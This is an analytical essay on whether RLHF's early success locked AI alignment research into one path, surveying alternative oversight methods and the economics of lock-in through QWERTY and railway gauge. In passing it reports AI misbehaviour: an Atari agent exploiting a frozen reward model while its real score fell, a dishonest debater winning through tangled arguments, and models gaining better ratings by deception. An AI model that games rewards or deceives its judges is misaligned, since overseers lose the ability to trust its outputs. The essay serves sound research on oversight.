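# Path dependence and lock-in in AI safety research after the success of preference-based training

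## Preference-based training and the other approaches to oversight

Preference-based training methods shape an AI model's behaviour through judgements of which of its outputs is better. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for further training. RLHF took its modern form in 2017 and became the usual way to turn a language model trained on raw text into an assistant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational technique of current work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and reports that all the leading laboratories use it.

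Researchers proposed other ideas in the same years. Some suggested having AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, or having people break down hard questions with help from AI. Others wanted machines to treat human goals as unknown and infer them, or thought that theorists should first work out what a goal-directed system is. None of these ideas spread as RLHF did. The early success of preference-based training may have made the other approaches harder to fund and publish. If so, the present mix of research is path dependent, meaning that it depends partly on the order in which things happened and not only on the merits of each approach today.

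RLHF crowded out other approaches to oversight if, because it gave useful results first, they had less money, fewer researchers or fewer publications than they would have had if RLHF had failed or come later. Most of the difficulty in establishing this is that nobody can observe that alternative history. A smaller share of a growing field is not enough evidence. Suppose that a field grows from 100 researchers to 1,000 while the share working on one approach falls from 20 per cent to 5. The approach has still grown from 20 people to 50. To establish crowding out, one would have to show that it would have had more than 50 people without RLHF, even though part of the field's growth may itself be due to RLHF.

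There are two other possible explanations. The alternatives may not have been ready, in which case they would have stayed small whatever happened to RLHF. Or RLHF's early success may have helped them by supplying tools and trained people. Which explanation is plausible for a given approach depends a good deal on how it works and which parts it shares with RLHF.

### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward, which is easy for a game with a score and hard for a task such as a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the programmer's formula with one learned from human judgements. Contractors watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each clip one or two seconds long, and marked the better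 one, called a tie, or declined to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds, and a task needed only 30 minutes to five hours of human time, because people saw less than 1 per cent of what the system did.

A reward model covers the rest. It is a neural network that gives each output a score r, and training fits the scores to the recorded choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking:

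P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B - r_A))

Only the difference between the scores matters, as in chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model scores output A at 1.2 and output B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(-0.8)), or about 0.69. When a person compares the two, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to their choice. The loss is 0.37 if they pick A and 1.17 if they pick B. A surprising choice also moves the scores further. If training adjusted the scores directly, one step of size one after the person picked B would lower A's score by 0.69, to 0.51, and raise B's by the same amount, to 1.09. The predicted probability that a person prefers A would drop to 0.36. In practice, the step changes the network's weights,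 which also changes the scores of many similar outputs. A few thousand comparisons can therefore yield scores for outputs that nobody has looked at.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its outputs score higher. For language models, developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gives the penalty in a general form that covers several measures of distance. A common choice subtracts β × ln(p_new/p_start) from each output's score, where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new and starting models give to that output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best model under this rule multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r_A - r_B)/β). With the scores above, this factor is about five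 when β is 0.5 and nearly 3,000 when β is 0.1.

Such large factors are dangerous because the reward model is reliable only on outputs like those that people compared. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the record of an Atari agent that trained against a frozen reward model. The predicted score kept rising while the real game score collapsed.

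Better statistics can reduce that problem, but they do little to stop people from misjudging work they do not understand. Casper and colleagues call this limit fundamental, meaning that a full remedy would no longer be a form of RLHF. They cite evaluators who missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries despite having unlimited time to check them. Some developers replace the human judge with an AI model that applies written principles. This is still preference-based training, and its results depend on how well that model judges.

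### The other approaches

Several of the alternatives start from that second problem. They belong to scalable oversight, a group of methods meant to let people judge work they could not judge unaided. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the goal as letting a less capable evaluator oversee a more capable model.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them told the most useful truth, and that verdict is the training signal. The hope is that a weak judge can settle very hard questions this way. For example, suppose one debater states how many prime numbers lie below some huge number, and then gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is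 false, at least one of the two counts must be false as well, and the opponent picks that half. They keep halving the range, about a hundred times for 2^100 numbers, until a single number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. In the idealised theory, debate lets a judge with only polynomial time decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Direct judging reaches only NP, the problems whose answers are quick to check. With human judges, the method depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that this assumption can fail when a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and tangled that the honest one has no short reply.

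Amplification builds the answer to a hard question from the answers to easier ones. In an example from Leike and colleagues, someone estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark would ask for the population, the yearly consumption per head and the usual storage time. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person poses subquestions to several copies of the current model and assembles an answer from the replies. The model is then trained to give that answer directly, which makes its copies better helpers, and the process repeats with slightly harder questions. The training signal is the answer that the person and the helpers produce together, and nobody grades the model's own output. In the plainest version, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, the model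 simply imitates that answer. The method assumes that people can split the questions that matter into parts they can handle. The 2018 experiments could not test this assumption because a hand-written program did the splitting.

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to the judge. Leike and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, start by training an agent on an easy task with ordinary reward modelling. That agent then helps people evaluate the next agent on a harder task, and so on. For example, a person who cannot read every draft of a novel could rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and track character development, each trained on human feedback for its own narrow task. The training signal is human feedback, as in RLHF, but the person giving it has help from AI. When they wrote, it was an open question whether small errors would grow from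 one level to the next.

Process supervision rewards the steps of a model's reasoning and not only its final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each line of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, and trained a reward model to predict the marks. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. Three steps at 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40 give about 0.38, so one doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score. The human judge has to follow each step but does not need to know whether the final answer is right. Unlike the signal in RLHF, the marks record correctness rather than preference. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) suggests that the difference between rewarding steps and rewarding answers may be larger outside mathematics,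 because in mathematics bad reasoning seldom reaches the right result.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an assistance game, in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows what it depends on. The robot starts with a range of guesses about the goal and narrows them by watching what the person does. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant of this kind to help build houses in Minecraft. During training, a simulated user knows the plan, the assistant does not, and both earn a point for each correct block. No one rates the assistant's behaviour, so it cannot win a better rating by deception, and learning what the user wants helps it earn points. Unlike RLHF, this approach requires designers to supply a realistic model of how people act and a distribution of the goals they might have. Leike and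 colleagues objected in 2018 that this replaces the problem of writing down a reward with that of writing down a prior over rewards. They added that real users, unlike the person in the game, are not fully aware of their own preferences.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, can also be used for oversight. In one technique, representation engineering, researchers give a model material about a concept such as honesty, record its internal activations, and find a direction in them that correlates with the concept. They can then monitor that direction while the model works, or shift the activations along it. The model is judged by its activations rather than its output, either by a researcher who interprets the direction or by an automatic detector built on that interpretation. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that such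 methods may fail where dangerous behaviour has no stable internal representation.

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on goal-directed systems, and it uses no training signal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, did much to associate it with alignment. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that since so little was known about the design of future systems, researchers should develop basic concepts likely to be useful for any design. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) divides the subject into four connected problems: how a system that is part of its environment can choose actions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can pass its goals on to a more capable successor, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. One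 of the paper's examples is a program that can take either five dollars or ten and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Given enough time, it finds a valid proof that taking the ten would bring nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the program does not take the ten, and anything follows from a false premise. Other theorists judge such work by checking the proofs and asking whether the concepts are the right ones. Leike and colleagues saw the results as intuition pumps for practical questions, and thought more work was needed before anyone could use them to align a real system.

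### Complements and substitutes

Two technologies are complements if wider use of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. We can make a first guess at whether an approach complements RLHF or substitutes for it by checking whether the approach contains a learned reward, the central part of RLHF.

| Approach | Signal | Who or what judges | Learned reward? |
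|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Verdict on the winner | A person, or a model that predicts the verdict | Yes, in most debates |
| Recursive reward modelling | Feedback on outputs | A person helped by earlier agents | Yes |
| Process supervision | A mark for each step | A person who checks the steps | Yes |
| Amplification | Answers from a person working with copies of the model | Nobody grades; the person assembles the answer | Optional |
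| Assistance games | Progress towards a goal hidden from the assistant | The goal itself, fixed in advance for training | Not as a fixed target |
| Interpretability | Internal activations | A researcher or a detector | No |
| Agent foundations | None | Other theorists | No |

Debate explicitly depends on preference-based training. Human time is too scarce for a person to judge every training debate, so Irving and colleagues planned to train a model on human verdicts, citing the 2017 work on preferences for the method, and have it judge most debates. Recursive reward modelling is RLHF with a better-informed judge. Researchers working on these methods can draw on the labelling routines, software and experience of RLHF teams. Amplification is an intermediate case. Its inventors used plain imitation in their experiments but expected many important applications to learn a reward from the amplified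 judge and train against it.

Assistance games are the clearest substitute for RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues present them as an alternative paradigm and sketch how they might replace RLHF in training language models. Christiano and colleagues remarked in 2017 that their own preference-based method could be seen as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. Even so, *The Specification Trap* (2025) observes that industry has largely moved past assistance games. Theorists still work on them, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* both appeared in July 2026.

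Dung and Mai sort the methods by a different test and get a different result. They ask which methods fit the usual sequence of training on text, then on demonstrations, then by RLHF, in which a model acquires most of its abilities early and the last stages only bring them out. Interpretability fits, though it contains no learned reward. Debate and amplification do not, because both assume that a model gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Researchers can borrow from RLHF when a method shares a component with it, but companies would have to rebuild their training to adopt a method that doesn't fit the sequence. Research on debate could therefore benefit from RLHF while companies still choose other methods for their products.

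A method that complements RLHF technically may still compete with it for funding and researchers, since a grant or doctoral student that goes to reward models does not go to debate. However, RLHF's known weaknesses are a reason to fund its complements. If people cannot judge hard tasks unaided, and every large developer relies on their judgements, then a method that improves those judgements is more valuable than it would be without RLHF. This argument does not apply to agent foundations, which can neither be used within RLHF nor replace it in a training run, and so competes with it only for people and funds. If RLHF crowded out other approaches, the decline should therefore be largest in assistance games and agent foundations. An even decline across all seven approaches would suggest another cause.

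### Four meanings of "harder"

An approach can become harder to pursue in at least four ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

An alternative to preference-based training may win fewer grants. The relevant measure is how likely a proposal of a given quality is to be funded. Funding totals are only partial evidence of this, because researchers who expect a refusal do not apply, and single cases are weaker evidence still. Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of AI safety work, and the US National Science Foundation both supported the Minecraft assistant, which shows that they were willing to fund a declared rival to RLHF but not how many similar proposals they turned down.

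Papers on a less popular approach, such as assistance games, may face lower acceptance rates, but a low number of published papers doesn't show this. If a conference accepts 40 of 200 papers on RLHF and 10 of 50 on assistance games, it publishes four times as many on RLHF even though the acceptance rate is 20% for both. Laidlaw and colleagues published their work on assistance games at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the most selective venues in the field. They attribute the lack of study of assistance games to technical obstacles, because planning under uncertainty about the goal seemed computationally intractable and nobody had good models of human behaviour. They do not mention hostile reviewers or a lack of money. Having succeeded, they may know less about barriers that stopped others, but their account fits the view that the method was not ready.

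Fewer people may learn the skills that approaches other than preference-based training require. Agent foundations requires logic and decision theory, assistance games require planning and models of human behaviour, and RLHF requires the engineering of large training runs. Students learn what their supervisors know and what employers ask for, so a shift in what they study can persist for years after funding for the other approaches returns. The shift can also begin before any funder or reviewer has rejected work on those approaches.

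The last meaning is access to models and computing power. Lightman and colleagues could fine-tune their large models from the base version of GPT-4 because they worked at OpenAI, which made it. They ran their controlled comparisons on smaller models pretrained with roughly 200 times less computing power. They released their 800,000 step labels, but a university group with the same idea could not have started from the same model. Laidlaw and colleagues, at Berkeley, designed their Minecraft task to be small enough for academic labs.

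Lacking access to a suitable model is a different problem from having no suitable model in existence. In 2018 Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but they tested debate on images of handwritten digits instead because even the best dialogue systems were still far below human level. That obstacle would have held debate back even if RLHF had never existed. By 2023 capable models existed, but their owners had reasons to keep them in-house, so the barrier outsiders faced then could be a consequence of commercial success.

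## The economic theory of lock-in and the dispute over it

Decades before RLHF existed, economists were arguing about whether a technology's early lead can shut out a better rival. Some held that when each new user benefits from earlier users' choices, a technology can take a whole market because it was ahead at the right moment. Others answered that large, avoidable losses rarely last, because somebody can profit by ending them. Both sides accept that history affects what people use today, but they disagree about how often the result is worse than it could have been, and about what "worse" means when nobody could have known better at the time.

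Lock-in is a state in which people keep choosing one option because it is ahead, and small incentives no longer change their choice. Lock-in and path dependence can each occur without the other, and neither has to involve a loss.

### David's three conditions

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) named three features of a production system that together can lock in one technique: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and investment that is hard to reverse. David's example was the typewriter keyboard. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, shows the same features more simply, and the economic historian Douglas Puffert uses it to illustrate them in a survey of path dependence.

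Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system must fit each other. A railway company replaces worn-out wagons with ones that fit the existing track, and worn-out track with track that fits the existing wagons. It almost never replaces everything at once, so the gauge stays the same even after all the original equipment is gone.

The second condition is increasing returns to adoption, which means that the next adopter gains more from choosing an option when more people have already adopted it. A new railway gains most by using the same gauge as its neighbours, because trains can then run through without unloading. This is a network effect, the kind of increasing return in which an option is worth more because others use it too. New lines have nearly always used the gauge of the lines they joined, even where their engineers favoured another.

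Investment that is hard to reverse creates switching costs. Spain's railways use a different gauge from France's, and the mismatch has become more of a burden as the two economies have become more integrated, but the estimated cost of conversion, five billion dollars, has ruled it out. Typists' investment is the skill they have built up on a particular keyboard layout.

According to Puffert, over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although most engineers have preferred something broader. The gauge comes from a group of coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for other railways. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches.

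### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked whether increasing returns are enough to produce lock-in when everyone chooses sensibly. In his model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, each when their old machine fails, so they cannot wait. Each picks whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it, and later adoptions do not change that return. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price of one to win customers.

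There are two types of adopter in equal numbers. R-types lean towards A and S-types towards B. If n_A and n_B people have already adopted each technology, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s are the amounts each past adoption adds to the payoff. They are positive if, for example, engineers improve a technology as they learn from its use.

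An S-type will abandon B for A once A's lead, n_A - n_B, exceeds (b_S - a_S)/s. This follows from comparing the two payoffs in the second row. Similarly, R-types switch to B once B's lead exceeds (a_R - b_R)/r. In Puffert's numerical version, each type initially gets 10 from its favourite and 8 from the other, and every adoption adds 0.1. Both thresholds are then 2/0.1, a lead of 20.

As long as the lead is smaller than that, R-types choose A and S-types choose B. Because they arrive in random order, A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, which makes it a random walk. If the lead passes 20, S-types start choosing A as well, and every later arrival adds to it. This makes the threshold an absorbing barrier. There is another on B's side, and a random walk between two such barriers is certain to reach one of them eventually.

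The order in which people arrive can decide which option they end up with. In a market of 1,000 people, 500 of each type, everyone ends up with A if the first 21 to arrive are R-types, and with B if the first 21 are S-types. If the types alternate, the market splits evenly and stays split.

The chance that A wins follows from an old argument about gambling, the gambler's ruin. Call the lead at which A takes over U, and the lead at which B takes over L. Every step of the walk is a fair bet, so the expected lead stays at zero however long the game runs. When the game ends, the lead is either +U, with probability p, or -L, with probability 1 - p. Therefore

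p × U - (1 - p) × L = 0, which gives p = L/(L + U).

Putting in L = (a_R - b_R)/r and U = (b_S - a_S)/s and multiplying above and below by r × s gives

P(A wins) = s(a_R - b_R) / [s(a_R - b_R) + r(b_S - a_S)].

With Puffert's payoffs, A's chance of winning is one half. If the S-types' preference were only half as strong, say 10 against 9, A would need a lead of 10 and would win two times out of three. Once A leads by d adopters, its chance is (L + d)/(L + U), where U is the lead A needs to win and L is the lead its rival needs. With Puffert's payoffs, a chance lead of five adopters therefore raises A's chance from 50 to 62.5 per cent.

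In a fair game of this kind, the average number of steps before reaching a barrier is L × U. With both barriers at 20, lock-in takes 400 adoptions on average. A market with 100 adopters would reach a barrier in about 9 per cent of cases.

### How everyone can choose well and the group lose

Nobody can call the winner wrong in this first example, because half of the adopters prefer each technology. The published version of the work, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), includes a second case in which all adopters have the same payoffs. Technology A gives its next user a payoff of 10 + 0.1n and technology B gives 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people who have already adopted that technology.

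The first person gets 10 from A or 4 from B, and takes A. The second gets 10.1 or 4, and so on. Nobody ever tries B, though after more than 30 adoptions B would pay its next user better than A would after the same number. The total payoff to N adopters is

A: 10N + 0.05N(N - 1)

B: 4N + 0.15N(N - 1).

The totals for A and B are equal at 61 adopters. With 100 adopters, A yields 1,495 and B would have yielded 1,885, so the group receives 390 less than it could have, even though each person made the best choice available.

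Somebody could get B started by paying each early user the difference. If no one has yet adopted A, the first user of B needs 6, the second 5.7, the third 5.4, and the payments stop after 20 people, when B pays 10 without help:

6 + 5.7 + 5.4 + ... + 0.3 = 20 × (6 + 0.3)/2 = 63.

Once A has 90 users it pays the next one 19. The first user of B then needs 15, and 50 people need something:

15 + 14.7 + 14.4 + ... + 0.3 = 50 × (15 + 0.3)/2 = 382.5.

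The delay makes the rescue six times as expensive and weakens the case for it. At the start, B gives the larger total if more than 61 people will ever adopt. After 90 adoptions of A, B gives the larger total only if more than 151 other people are still to adopt.

Arthur lists four properties of markets with increasing returns. The result may be inefficient, as it is here. It is inflexible once lock-in has occurred, since a small subsidy or tax changes nobody's decision. It is unpredictable, because even an observer who knows every preference and every payoff cannot forecast the final market shares. And it is non-ergodic, which means that small early accidents do not average out as the market grows. (The case with identical adopters has only the first two of these. A wins whatever the order of arrival, so this is lock-in to a worse technology without any path dependence.)

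Inflexibility makes the timing of an intervention important. In the earlier example with two types and barriers at 20, a subsidy of 0.5 for everyone who picks B, offered at the outset, moves the barriers so that A needs a lead of 25 and B only 15. A's chance of winning drops from 50 per cent to 37.5. If the subsidy arrives when A is already 40 ahead, even an S-type is better off with A by 2, so the extra 0.5 changes no one's choice. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite should help it at the beginning. He warned that later on, a small subsidy to the loser achieves nothing and a large one may drive out the leader instead.

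### Where the model does not produce lock-in

If returns diminish, each adoption makes a technology less attractive to the next user. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites. Adopters then turn to whichever technology is behind, so the lead stays within limits and the market settles at an even split no matter which adopters came first. If past adoptions make no difference, the lead changes at random and has no limit, but it tends to shrink as a share of all adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions, the lead is typically around 100, which puts each technology's share within about half a percentage point of 50 percent.

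Returns may also rise at first and then level off. Suppose that in Puffert's version a technology stops improving after 15 adoptions. An S-type then never gets more than 9.5 from A and always gets at least 10 from B. Both technologies survive, however far ahead one of them gets.

Strong differences in what people need have a similar effect. If each type valued its favourite at 12 and the other technology at 8, the barriers would be at 40 and lock-in would take 1,600 adoptions on average. Arthur's historical example is cotton spinning. Ring frames were more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades, while the older mules could handle more. Manufacturers had access to different cotton, and the two machines shared the market until the 1920s.

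### Increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, showed that neither increasing returns nor path dependence implies the other, so evidence of increasing returns is not enough to establish path dependence. In his examples, someone draws balls at random from an urn, puts them back and adds more according to a rule.

One urn starts with more brown balls than maroon ones. Drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour. Drawing a brown ball adds several brown balls, with later brown draws adding more. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time, so both have increasing returns. But the returns to brown are so much stronger that the urn becomes almost entirely brown in the long run, whatever the early draws were.

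Another urn starts with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown are linked in the same way. Drawing a colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But it makes the colour's pair more likely, and the final balance between the two pairs depends on the early draws. Complementary options can therefore produce path dependence even if none has increasing returns on its own.

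Page attributes path dependence to adoptions that lower the value of the other options. He imagines a salesman who repeatedly visits five people, each time offering one of two keyboards. If each sale makes that keyboard more valuable to everyone else and leaves the value of the other unchanged, all five people end up owning both, whichever sells first. But suppose each sale lowers the value of the other keyboard. If the two keenest customers both happen to buy one kind, the other may never sell, whereas if they buy one of each, both kinds survive. Limits on money, time or space make options compete in this way. With a fixed grant budget, for example, money spent on one project is unavailable to another. Increasing returns then amplify the difference that the limit has created.

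Page and Arthur draw different conclusions from the petrol car's victory over steam and electric cars around 1900. Arthur pointed to engineering work from the 1970s suggesting that steam might have been the better choice with equal development. Page answers that petrol had by far the largest increasing returns, because most Americans lived in rural areas and petrol, unlike electricity, could be carried in a can. He thinks petrol would probably win nearly every time if history were rerun a million times. They disagree about how good steam cars would have become, and no one built the cars needed to find out.

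### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that writers on the subject were conflating claims of very different strength. They proposed three degrees of path dependence, which the technologies A and B can illustrate.

| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasted, and nothing was lost | A and B are equally good |
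| Second | The choice turned out worse, but nobody could have foreseen it | B would have been better, and no one knew how its payoffs would rise |
| Third | The choice was worse, and a known and workable remedy existed | People knew B's payoffs and could have arranged to adopt it at a cost below the gain |

They consider the first two commonplace. A firm keeps using old machines it has already paid for, and people who act on limited knowledge sometimes regret the result. Only the third conflicts with standard economics, because in that case sensible people pass up an available gain. The costs of arranging a change count too, so staying with A is efficient if moving everyone to B would cost more than B is worth.

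They then asked under what conditions Arthur's second example would be a case of the third kind. The loss was unforeseeable if nobody knows B's payoffs, and if everybody knows them, people will act on that knowledge. If a user's payoff keeps rising as others join, as it does with a telephone network, then with 100 users B is worth about 34 to each of them and A about 20, and Liebowitz and Margolis expect informed users to choose B. Arthur intended the payoff to depend only on how many people adopted earlier, but then everyone would rather go last, and the example does not explain why anyone adopts anything. His assumption that old machines fail and force a choice does start the process, but it also removes one way people might act on foresight.

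Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that an owner of B could pay the first users to adopt it and charge the later ones. In the example, the owner would pay the first 20 users a total of 63 units. The next 80 would together gain 948 units more from B than if each received the 10 that the first user of A gets, and the owner could charge for much of that gain. A's owner could also offer inducements, but would have less to offer, because with 100 expected users B creates 1,885 units of value and A creates 1,495. Liebowitz and Margolis put these totals at 2,090 and 1,450 because they read the payoffs in steps of ten users and counted one step of B too many, but B's owner outbids A's with either set of figures. They found it hard to see how a large, known loss could survive such competition, and said that no one had documented a convincing case.

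The argument is strong where somebody owns the better option and can see that it is better. Arthur had noted from the start that his model does not cover patented techniques or trade secrets. Many techniques, including most published research methods, have no owner who could help the first users and recover the cost from later ones. Without an owner, foresight alone is not enough to prevent lock-in. If all 100 users of a network expect the others to choose A, each is right to choose A, since a lone user of B would get about 4. Arthur added in his 1989 article that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

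### Replies from David and Puffert

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David (2000) objected that the three degrees classify results by their efficiency, while path dependence is a property of the process. A process is path dependent if the effects of its early history persist, whether the result is good or bad. He also found the third degree close to self-contradictory. If everyone knew they would gain from a change even after paying all its costs, the old state would hardly last long enough for anyone to study. Liebowitz and Margolis could reply that this is why they expect such cases to be rare. The two sides are closer on that question than their language suggests, and the remaining dispute is whether second-degree losses matter.

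David thinks they do, because the cost of a remedy can itself be a result of the path. In the example of two technologies with identical adopters, suppose that 240 people will adopt in all. If everyone had used B from the start, the total payoff would have been 9,564, against 5,268 with A. But if 90 people have already taken A, the other 150 now do slightly better by following them, with 3,967.5 against 3,952.5 from B. Leaving things alone at that point is efficient by Liebowitz and Margolis's test, but the group has still lost more than 4,000 units, which a subsidy of 63 at the right time would have saved. David adds that people put a good deal of effort into repairs and workarounds that make an unfortunate choice bearable. A later observer finds a tolerable situation and may not notice how much effort the repairs took.

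Puffert puts most weight on ignorance. In the cases that interest economic historians, people usually could not tell how a new technique would develop, and lock-in may happen before anyone finds out. Early railway builders served local traffic and did not expect their lines to form a continental network. Their choices were reasonable at the time, but that does not make the consequences small. Puffert also points out that foresight matters only because such processes have several possible outcomes, since nobody would need foresight if a market reached the best result from any starting point.

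Puffert's best evidence that a loss can persist after people recognise it is the small British coal wagon. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking these wagons in 1915, but they stayed in use until after the Second World War. Puffert cites research by Scott, who estimated that replacing them could have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent, with a return to society of about 24 per cent a year. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, and the law required railways to haul them at set rates or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. They were replaced after the state nationalised both industries. Puffert thinks this may be a loss of the third degree, but he is not certain because Scott did not work out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble. An earlier study by Van Vleck had defended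 the small wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, though Scott found that few customers benefited from them.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that evidence cannot settle claims about how good an undeveloped option would have become. For example, someone may say that electric cars would be better than petrol cars today if engineers had worked on them for a century. No one can refute this, they observe, because no one knows what that work would have discovered, and no one can confirm it either.

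### The QWERTY keyboard

The two sides have argued longest over the typewriter keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, arrived at something close to the present layout by trial and error while trying to stop his machine's type bars from jamming. The gunmaker Remington began to manufacture the machine in 1873. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 such machines at the start of the 1880s. Other makers soon found ways to avoid the jams without Sholes's layout. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that are enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

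David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. All three of his conditions then applied. A typist's skill had to match the machine. The more offices had QWERTY machines, the more reason typists had to learn QWERTY, and the more typists knew it, the more reason offices had to buy those machines. Retraining a typist was expensive, while manufacturers could by then change a machine's keys cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists.

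David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as evidence that the world had settled on the wrong keyboard layout. The Navy tested a keyboard that August Dvorak had helped to design and patent in 1932, and reported that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, went back to the original report. Lewin (2001) describes their criticisms in a sympathetic review, *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. The Navy had truncated its sample of QWERTY typists, which made the comparison unreliable. Liebowitz and Margolis also strongly suspected that Dvorak, who owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, had helped to run the experiments.

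Liebowitz and Margolis give more weight to Earle Strong's 1956 study for the US government. The reference article *Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Strong retrained a group of typists on Dvorak's layout, and that they needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then gave them further training alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability, who practised on their own keyboard. The Dvorak group showed no advantage, and Strong advised against switching. This is a better test of retraining than a before-and-after comparison, because typists improve with practice on any keyboard. Lewin notes that Liebowitz and Margolis thought this study had faults too.

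Later ergonomic research finds a small advantage for Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis cite estimates of two to six per cent, and the ergonomist Donald Norman, whom Puffert consulted, puts it at about ten. These figures do not make a strong case for retraining. At five per cent, a typist would need some 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time typing, to recover the 100 hours spent regaining the old speed, and would still have to find a Dvorak keyboard at every new job. Puffert accepts that switching is not worthwhile, but thinks QWERTY is somewhat less efficient than a keyboard people could choose today if they were starting afresh. On this evidence, QWERTY is at most a modest loss of the second degree, and David's ten-day figure does not hold.

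The critics have weaker evidence about how QWERTY came to win. They showed that typists on other keyboards had also won speed contests, which counts against popular stories that a single contest decided the matter, but David's argument depended on who taught typing. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists for the offices that bought their machines, but they offered no evidence that any did so in the years when QWERTY took over. They also inferred from fierce competition between manufacturers that QWERTY must have been the most effective system available. Puffert points out that a large supply of trained typists would have given QWERTY the same advantage with customers.

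Some historians doubt that the QWERTY layout was an accident. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, examined it together with national variants such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, and found that each was a highly efficient answer to the needs of its users and the technical problems of its time. That would explain why manufacturers first adopted these layouts, but not why people kept them after the technical problems had gone. Sholes himself kept looking for a better layout, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that he applied for a patent on a different one in 1889, the year before he died.

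## How lock-in could arise among researchers, funders and reviewers

Most research methods have no price and no owner, so models of lock-in in typewriters and railways fit a scientific field only loosely. Researchers also stake their reputations on the methods they choose, and they seldom know in advance how good a method will be. Philosophers, economists and management scholars have built simulations with some of these features. In many of these simulations, a good approach can lose for reasons largely unrelated to its merit, but how often this happens depends heavily on the modeller's assumptions.

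### A simulation of competing paradigms

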